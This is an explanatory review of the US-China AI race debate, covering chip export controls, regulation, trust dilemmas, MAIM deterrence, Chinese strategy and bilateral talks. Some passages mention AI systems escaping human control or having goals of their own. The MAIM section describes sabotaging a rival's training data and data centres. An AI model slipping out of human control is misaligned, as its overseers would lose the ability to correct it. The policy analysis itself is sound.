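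In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the science behind the new chemical industry. Ding argues that the United States still pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing across its economy and trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

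Ding and Allan Dafoe make a similar argument about military power, again using electricity as their example. Katzke and Futerman draw on this argument to suggest that a rival could probably keep up militarily if AI spread gradually through the economy.

If Ding is right, a government that wants to lead should worry less about who has the best model and more about training many people to apply AI and helping ordinary firms adopt it. NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons*, which summarizes a discussion among officials, diplomats and industry figures, describes a related mistake in which democracies concentrate on having the most capable model and invest too little in market share and supply chains.

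The usual statistics on the AI race compare spending, which wouldn't show how many factories and hospitals use the technology even if the figures were accurate. American private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, according to Brookings' *Middle-power AI agency*. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, and China is already strong in robotics and industrial automation.

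The main doubt about Ding's argument is whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. Factories took decades to adopt electric power partly because people had to redesign them. If AI systems can do much of the redesigning, adoption could be much faster. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, as Rendall and colleagues note. Ding's history is probably the better guide to economic power over several decades. It is less reassuring about a cyberweapon, which could do its damage before most of the economy had adopted AI.

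### Withholding chips or selling them

Americans who want their country to lead in AI disagree about whether to sell advanced chips to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the most powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and it tightened the rules in later years. Biden's officials expected the shortage to slow Chinese developers.

Several Trump officials drew the opposite conclusion. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, wanted the world to run on American technology. On this view, every Nvidia chip sold abroad keeps a customer away from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and helps fund the next generation of American chips. This argument is about market share, unlike Ding's, which is about how widely a country uses AI at home.

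Trump's policy has moved between the two positions. In 2025 his administration first blocked and then allowed sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It later decided to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 in return for a 25 percent fee. CEPA's *Pax Silica* points out that the administration was meanwhile asking its partners to coordinate their own export controls. It quotes the analyst Pablo Chavez, who says Washington expects discipline from the coalition while making exceptions for itself.

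The administration also uses export controls where Biden's didn't. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the order that shut down Anthropic's two strongest models in June 2026 was the first American export control on an AI model. They doubt that such controls can stop advanced AI from spreading.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies have a large lead in computing power partly because of the chip controls. Its paper cites an estimate that Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. If the estimate is roughly right, it favours restriction. Each sale to Chinese developers helps them because they can't easily get equivalent chips elsewhere, and Huawei can't supply the rest of the world soon.

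The advantage may not last. Aschenbrenner expected China to make adequate chips in large quantities within a few years and to build power stations faster than the United States. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire American system. Restriction also encourages Chinese engineers to work more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training costs of about $6 million for a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, though it probably spent far more on development overall.

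Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia expected one set of restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. The better choice also depends on timing. Slowing China matters more than keeping Chinese customers if the crucial advances in AI come within a few years, but market share could matter more over 20 years.

### Does regulation lose the lead?

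Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the idea that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race and deal with the damage afterwards "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to security than unregulated AI takes away.

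The evidence on how long leads last comes mainly from benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

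These figures make the lead look more fragile than it may be. When the best models get nearly every question right, the gap between their scores shrinks, even if one would be far better at harder work. The figures also stop in early 2025 and cover only public models, while American companies now have stronger unreleased ones.

Abiri argues that good regulation can speed companies up. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut their authorisation time by 40 percent, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress gave the regulator more money and set deadlines for its reviews.

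These examples show that well-run regulators work faster than badly run ones, but not that regulation is faster than no regulation, because a drug company still waits almost ten months. And the British firms may have attracted more investment because the scheme selected firms that were already promising.

Abiri offers more useful evidence from China. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. Most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once companies had standardised their documents. So China does regulate its developers, and a new rule may delay releases much more at first than it does later. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be a serious burden. OpenAI says its own stricter requirements slow its releases, which suggests that some good rules cause delays too.

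Abiri thinks being first would bring little security, because adversaries would soon have the same capabilities and nobody would have built defences. AI would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first. Later it would make biological weapons easier to produce, and eventually developers might deploy systems they couldn't control.

The best reply is that leads are short but could still be decisive at the right moment. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might settle the contest if AI systems begin to improve themselves so quickly that they go from human-level to far stronger within a few months. Abiri's own evidence adds to this worry, because a two-month delay from safety rules would barely affect a country that is two years ahead but would erase most of a three-month lead. Abiri concedes that a year of decisive superiority might justify the sacrifice.

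But even this reply doesn't support scrapping oversight. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that developers can use some of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months to check that they can control their systems, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. He also thinks China could steal the best American models unless AI companies greatly improve their security, so the lead depends on precautions that companies have been slow to take.

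The delay would also require American companies to stop racing one another. A company with a domestic competitor a month behind has little time to spare, even if China is two years behind.

Amodei's position has changed, and it now combines the aim of leading in AI with regulation at home. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He still wants an alliance of democracies to use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Rules at home can be compatible with controls abroad because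 a country can protect its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding itself up.

### Would a decisive lead provoke a war?

Katzke and Futerman claim that the most ambitious version of the argument defeats itself even if one grants its premise. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, Chinese leaders have a strong reason to stop the Americans from building it. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited.

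An American project could avoid that danger in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States wouldn't need to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but that would be hard because the project needs so much electricity and so many chips and scientists. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time for safety. Chinese spying wouldn't solve the problem either. If China can steal the technology, the United States loses its lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

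A lead in AI would be most valuable if capability jumped suddenly and the resulting system could defeat any army. The race would also be most dangerous then, because engineers would have little time to learn how to control the system. If they lost control of it, their own country would be as defenceless as its enemies.

If a country succeeded, the few people in charge of its AI system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals. A democracy that built superintelligence quickly and secretly could lose the political checks that made its victory seem desirable. Amodei shares some of this concern. In a January 2026 essay reported by The Decoder, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This limit is sensible, but someone would have to enforce it against the people who controlled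 the AI.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other does too. The table gives one state's payoffs in their example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone, which is 2 here. A state that trusted its safety methods and didn't expect an attack might put that payoff at 8, and it would then need to see more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back. If the payoff were above 10, the state would race whatever its rival did. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is about the size of this payoff.

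Another of their examples shows why a government might race even while fearing disaster. In it, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. But it also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead, but it would stop if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

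Each side's expectations of its rival therefore matter a great deal, and people who write about the race can change them. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* helps create the dangerous world it describes. In a trust dilemma this could happen quite directly, because each side has more reason to race once it believes the other will.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would collapse because either side could gain too much by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project, since it would look very different from civilian AI and wouldn't be part of the ordinary economy. That is hard to accept because private companies build the most advanced models with the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Inspectors might miss a project inside a large commercial data centre, even if they could spot a secret government one.

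### Deterrence instead of monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect an American bid for monopoly to provoke China, but they don't trust a voluntary pause. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at domination. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly tamper with the training data or degrade the training process so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and as a last resort it could bomb the building or threaten other targets. Putting data centres underground wouldn't fully protect them, because insiders and hackers could still get in, and construction would take three to five times as long.

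Under this strategy, states would still compete by making their own chips and drones, recruiting foreign scientists and using AI in their economies and armed forces. They would also work to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. But they would give up trying to gain control over everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think the resulting stalemate could delay superintelligence and prevent many of the ways people might lose control of it.

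The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the trigger for a response is harder to recognize with AI. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state may not be able to tell a training run that will produce superintelligence from one that will produce a better chatbot. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A state might therefore sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

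Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that it is difficult to set thresholds and monitor rival projects. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend clear warnings, openness about data centres and formal understandings not to fortify them. They dismiss a pause because they think rivals lack the trust it needs, but these measures would require some of the same trust. Still, their proposal requires less than a full treaty, because states could begin with threats they can already make.

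### Caution and competition

In Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky contrasts a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame. People in the caution frame fear that developers will lose control of AI, or that countries will fight over what it makes possible, so they want to slow down and build trust between the great powers. People in the competition frame care more about who makes the decisions when AI transforms the world. They want to speed up the developers and countries they trust, and often favour a more confrontational foreign policy.

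The frames can overlap. Someone who mainly fears an accident might still want to move fast now, so that a careful country can get far enough ahead to slow down later. Aschenbrenner makes this kind of argument when he proposes using a lead to work on safety.

Karnofsky gives serious weight to both frames and lists questions that might decide between them:

- How hard is it to build AI that does what people intend?
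- How soon will transformative AI arrive, and how suddenly will it improve?
- Will governments or private companies lead its development?
- Are some governments more likely than others to use it carefully and humanely?
- What should a government or company do with such a lead once it has one?

How hard AI is to control matters most. If control is easy, the government that builds the system first can probably use it, so that government's character becomes very important. If control is hard, even a careful government may do no better than a cruel one if it rushes. In an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the danger from inadequate safety work ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent.

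Knowing how quickly AI will improve gives limited help in choosing between competition and caution. A sudden improvement would make a short lead more valuable, which favours competition, but it would also give people less time to correct mistakes, which favours caution.

Karnofsky expects people to overrate the competition frame, partly because they find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to prevent an impersonal disaster, and are too confident about which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company or country can also be lucrative. Falling behind a feared rival is easier to imagine than AI with goals of its own, which still sounds to many people like science fiction.

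These reasons explain why the competition frame might attract more support than it deserves, but they don't refute its premises. Someone with no taste for rivalry could compare how two governments treat their citizens, find a large difference, and want the better one to lead. They would still have to show that racing makes that outcome more likely.

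## Are the United States and China in an AI race?

Americans who want their country to lead in AI often assume that China is racing against them. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the race and the talk about it as separate dangers, either of which could lead developers to neglect safety or bring governments closer to conflict. Two governments that are racing need an agreement that each can verify, but better information might be enough if one government only imagines that the other is racing.

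### Four kinds of race

People use the word "race" for at least four situations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Kind of race | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Two states build up their forces against each other unusually fast | Military spending on both sides that grows far faster than normal because of the rivalry |
| Security dilemma | Steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response | Measures by one state that lead to countermeasures by the other |
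| Commercial technology race | Companies compete for customers, staff and investors | Changes in revenue and market share, frequent releases, price cuts |
| Race to a single finish line | Each state tries to be first to build a technology that would settle the contest | State projects with that goal, concentrated computing power, secrecy, and reason to think the winner would keep its lead |

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which military spending grows by more than 10 percent a year after inflation, compared with a normal 4 to 5 percent. The US military spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Doubling that sum within a year would have increased the whole budget by only 0.7 percent.

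Spending on AI has risen since then. By a narrower count, the Pentagon's request for AI funding grew about 31 percent a year, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is fast, but the sums are still too small to affect total military spending much. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the defence budget at about 1 percent.

The test leaves out private companies, which do most of the spending on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, almost as much as the Pentagon's budget in 2020. Scharre replies that little private investment goes into weapons. That is a good reason not to call the competition an arms race, but it won't reassure anyone who expects the country with the best commercial model to win the next war. Hatz found that most scholars agree with Scharre that "arms race" is the wrong name,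 although they accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" fits better. Suppose one army automates its missile defences to respond in a fraction of a second. Its rival automates its attacks to keep up, and both armies then have less human control and no advantage. High-speed trading has already caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can make every exchange stop trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can make two armies stop in the same way.

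Militaries might also put AI systems into service before testing them properly. When the US military was developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, schedule pressure led it to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows only that militaries will take such shortcuts when they are in a hurry.

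A state in a security dilemma is sometimes right to compete. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who points out that making a rival less secure can deter it from attacking. Competing is a mistake when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off.

### What China is trying to do

A race to a single finish line needs at least two governments trying to win it. American strategists usually take the finish line to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people, or the superintelligence that might follow.

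Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that China is not in an AI race with the United States. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he describes the story of China racing as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

China's published plans mostly support this view. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The initiative aims to spread AI through many industries, raise growth and cope with demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". English readers may read too much into even that, because the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose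 artificial intelligence".

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee much the same in April 2026. According to Chan (2026), Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and schools. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, with detailed technical reports. A government that thought these models would soon determine which country dominated the world would probably stop companies from releasing them.

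Some evidence points the other way. In 2017 China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Its new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, particularly on chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. These actions show that China wants to be strong in AI and to protect what it has, but they would make sense whether or not Beijing expected superintelligence.

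The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, say they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while OpenAI has received $13 billion from Microsoft. These figures compare selected companies, so they don't measure the gap between the two countries. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that anyone can tell almost any story about the race by choosing the right statistics.

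China's investment is also hard to interpret because a shortage of chips and capital would look much like a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on AGI and ever more computing power when they have fewer advanced chips. They might change their minds if they had more. How Beijing uses the chips it already has is therefore better evidence of its interest. It hasn't gathered them into one national project, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. China could have a secret project, and Rendall and colleagues limit their conclusion to what China says and does in public.

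In April, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have stayed that close partly by using their chips more efficiently, and probably also by smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that copies well can stay close to the leader without planning to overtake it, so a gap of a few months is poor evidence about China's aims.

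Chan thinks China is running several other races, to make AI cheap, get people to use it and put it into machines. It is doing well in them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on the Hugging Face platform, and one Chinese company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If Jeffrey Ding is right that wide adoption matters more than invention, these races could affect national power more than a race to AGI.

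### Is the contest real whatever Beijing calls it?

Some analysts give less weight to China's stated aims. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. A country could gain a dangerous lead without planning to, and Chinese leaders could change their plans. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

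These are good reasons for the United States to watch China closely and protect its own models. They make a weaker case for a race to a finish line. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line. The space race had a clear end when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, whereas AI companies keep releasing better models and their competitors copy them.

Arbel and Tokson's best example of a leader helping its rivals by speeding up is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first "reasoning" model, a type that does extra computation before it answers. OpenAI didn't reveal its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and other companies moved their researchers onto it. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

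Some technologies are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits, have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and practical know-how. AI depends both on ideas, which anyone can learn from a paper, and on chips, which only a few factories can make. A country might therefore hold a lasting lead in hardware even if it couldn't keep its ideas secret.

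A lead might also grow if AI systems could improve themselves. Arbel and Tokson reply that the lead would last only if the improvements compounded exponentially, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. China may have the advantage in electricity. Even if Arbel and Tokson are right, a lead of a few months might be enough, as Aschenbrenner argues.

The commercial race is much easier to establish. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The economist Diane Coyle agrees that the leading companies are in a nearly zero-sum contest for market share. In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), she calls it tempting but misleading to treat their rivalry as one between nations. American companies would still have reasons to hurry if China stopped developing AI, so American officials can't attribute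 all of the pressure to China.

### Who uses the race argument, and for what

The Transformer investigation traces how American companies have used the fear of China. It draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two aren't independent evidence, but many of the investigation's examples are on the public record.

| Who | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | 2017 | Billions of dollars in government funding |
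| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | 2018 | Fewer limits on technology such as facial recognition |
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety |
| The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds | 2025 | Fewer state laws on AI |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules |

SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". However, China also makes its own developers pass a security assessment.

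OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and brought it into every policy proposal. One proposal would have let AI companies train more freely on copyrighted material. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives this as an example of how companies use the race to oppose particular rules.

Altman's 2017 appeal is the most revealing case because a government official assessed it. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

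Politicians of both parties make similar arguments. Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China through innovation instead of "European style regulations". Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind in everything. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Altman telling a Senate hearing in 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

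Anthropic uses the idea of an AI race to defend limits on selling chips to China, while Nvidia uses it to oppose them. Since people use the idea to support policies they already want, its popularity in Washington is weak evidence that it is true.

But a speaker who benefits from a claim may still believe it, and the claim may be correct. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund after publishing his essay, and the fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in chips, energy and data centres. He may well have made those investments because he believed what he wrote. The idea also came from outside business. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded several of the institutions that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China and AGI. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

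### How a false belief could start a race

A mistaken belief that China is racing could lead the United States to act in ways that make China race. Arbel and Tokson describe how this might happen:

1. American officials come to believe that China is racing towards superintelligence.
2. They speed up their own projects, restrict China's access to chips and announce that they intend to dominate.
3. Chinese officials see a threat and start a large programme of their own.
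4. American officials take the Chinese programme as proof that they were right.

A small change in belief can be enough to start a race. With the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state should hold back only if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Suppose American officials put that chance at 20 percent, so they hold back. A false report of a secret Chinese project then lowers their estimate to 10 percent, so they race. Once Chinese officials can see this, they do better by racing too, which makes the false report come true. Each side ends up with 1 point instead of 10.

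The opposite mistake is also harmful. If China were racing and American officials believed it wasn't, the United States would hold back alone, its worst outcome in this example. Playing down the race is therefore no safer than exaggerating it, unless the evidence supports playing it down.

To show that American fears started a race, a historian would have to establish that Chinese leaders changed policy because of an American measure and wouldn't have done so anyway. The best evidence so far comes from chips. China already wanted a strong chip industry and in 2014 set out plans to lead the world by 2030. But Chan says two waves of American controls, during Trump's first term and then in 2022 and 2023, pushed Chinese leaders into a far more urgent effort to make the whole supply chain self-sufficient. He compares this effort to the Manhattan Project.

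Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. This shift isn't strong evidence of the Chinese government's plans, because customers had to buy more local chips anyway once they couldn't get the best American ones.

Fear of losing a race to AGI was one of the motives for Biden's controls, according to Transformer. So there is decent evidence that American fears led to the controls and that the controls led to a Chinese chip programme. But nobody has shown that China is using the programme to pursue superintelligence. Signs of that would include a central project with a large share of the country's chips, an end to open publication by the leading laboratories, and official plans that made superintelligence a national goal. The case would be stronger still if internal documents gave American policy as the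 reason.

The evidence on safety is thinner. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark can't show that Chinese policy changed, but it suggests how American rhetoric could make Chinese AI less safe.

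Describing AI as a race can also harm Americans even if China does not respond. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". If his department cut its testing to move faster, American soldiers would face more danger whether or not China was racing.

### Official talks between the two governments

Scharre recommended in 2021 that governments stop talking about an AI arms race and look for modest ways to build confidence. The United States and China have begun some efforts to build confidence.

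At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks would serve American security by giving Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

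Later that month, President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The White House said that Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials who speak of superintelligence may now mean any AI, so vocabulary is a worse guide to either country's aims.

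American officials gave different impressions of how far the talks had got by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a new dialogue in which the two sides would warn each other of serious incidents and share methods for testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described only technical conversations and told reporters there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Both accounts could be true if the governments had agreed to talk but hadn't yet agreed on anything else.

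Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions alone, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. If both armies kept to this, it would address the danger that worries Scharre most. But neither government has announced any way to check compliance, and an army can hide how much it has automated more easily than it can hide a missile.

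The rivalry over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, and China threatened countermeasures. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Neither government has publicly proposed such a limit in the talks.

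## Can the framings be combined?

Governments already mix the framings. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, American officials restricted China's access to chips and also talked with China about keeping AI under human control. Judging whether such a mixture makes sense requires a theory of how the concerns fit together. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) is the fullest attempt to join economics and security. It uses the idea of an externality to work out which goods and technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of government.

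### A formula for strategic assets

Officials often call a technology "strategic" when they only mean that it is important. Ding and Dafoe propose a narrower test:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how much the asset adds to a country's economic or military strength. The externality is the effect on the rest of the country that a company or a single branch of the armed forces has no reason to consider. Nationalization here means how far that effect helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, rather than state ownership.

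Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them. A new brewing technique might give the first company to master it a lasting advantage, but beer matters little to national power. Even nuclear weapons could score low if governments already take full account of their effects, because the formula measures how much extra attention an asset needs.

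Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality, which they call logics. Under the cumulative logic, early advantages build on themselves and shut out latecomers. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset improves much of the economy or the armed forces, but whoever pays for it can't collect most of the benefit. The dependency logic covers essential goods that have few suppliers and few substitutes, so an enemy could cut off the supply.

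| Logic | Important, but no externality | Externality, but rivals share it | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, an international fusion experiment | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Genetic engineering since 1980 |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Computer chips since 1980 |

Developing aircraft engines takes so much money and experience that China's defence firms still lagged behind the leading producers despite government support. Railways in the United States illustrate the infrastructure logic. Between 1850 and 1890, they let workers move, factories grow and fresh food reach distant cities.

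Armed forces can neglect infrastructure too. The German navy started work on radar in the early 1930s and at first had better equipment than the British, but it told the air force nothing. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters took off to meet it. The British had meanwhile built radar into a working air defence system.

Nitrates are the classic case of dependency. Germany needed them for explosives, but Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British navy blocked the shipments during the First World War. Germany might have lost much earlier if its chemists hadn't learned to make a synthetic substitute.

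Some assets combine all three logics. The oil industry is hard for newcomers to enter, oil improves almost every other industry, and an enemy can cut off the supply. The logics can also conflict. When Winston Churchill considered switching the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster ships with a longer range against replacing Britain's plentiful coal with oil from distant oilfields.

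### American mistakes over Japan

In the 1980s and early 1990s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in technology, and the government and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe find that these lists included assets that weren't strategic and missed some that were.

Officials relied too much on the label "high-tech". The Commerce Department counted whole industries, so its category for office and computing machines included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead, the calculated trade balance for 1985 to 1988 changed from a $17 billion deficit to a $3.5 billion surplus. Four influential reports also listed biotechnology as critical, mostly with medicine in mind, but none addressed whether it already had enough federal money.

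In 1986 the US government declared the entire machine tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many of these tools were standard models that no single country dominated. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were starting to make America less dependent on Japan. America was really dependent on only a few specialised machines, such as grinders for ceramics.

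Meanwhile, the Pentagon overlooked rayon. In November 1988 Avtex, a clothing company, announced that it was closing. It was the only producer of the rayon fibres used in American missiles and rockets, and the remaining supply would have run out before officials could approve a substitute. They had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open.

The Pentagon knew software was important but neglected its value as shared infrastructure. Its weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. It tried to standardise on a new language, Ada, but the office in charge never had a budget above $7 million, and the air force sent nobody to a conference on common standards. Ada also made it harder to borrow from commercial software, which was advancing much faster.

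Ding and Dafoe don't present these cases as proof of their theory. Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine tool industry anyway, so the mistaken policy may have done little harm. Errors are also easy to find 30 years later when the formula used to find them has factors that nobody has to measure. The formula is useful in practice because it makes officials consider separately whether an asset matters, whether anyone is neglecting it, and whether the benefit would stay in the country.

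### Chips and safety research

AI has elements of all three logics, but Ding and Dafoe think the infrastructure logic matters most. AI can improve many industries, and investors can't capture most of those gains, so a government that wants the full benefit may have to invest for decades. Ding later developed this argument into his case for wide adoption. He and Dafoe think supply dependency, especially on chips, gets disproportionate attention.

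Ding and Dafoe's example of a conflict between logics is export controls on chipmaking equipment. American companies had about half of the world market, so the United States could exploit China's dependence on them. But these companies also need large revenues to stay ahead, and European and Japanese competitors could pick up the sales they lost in China. By the formula, chipmaking equipment is strategic on both counts, but that doesn't settle whether a government should allow its export. They also warn that governments often waste money when they try to pick winning industries, even strategic ones.

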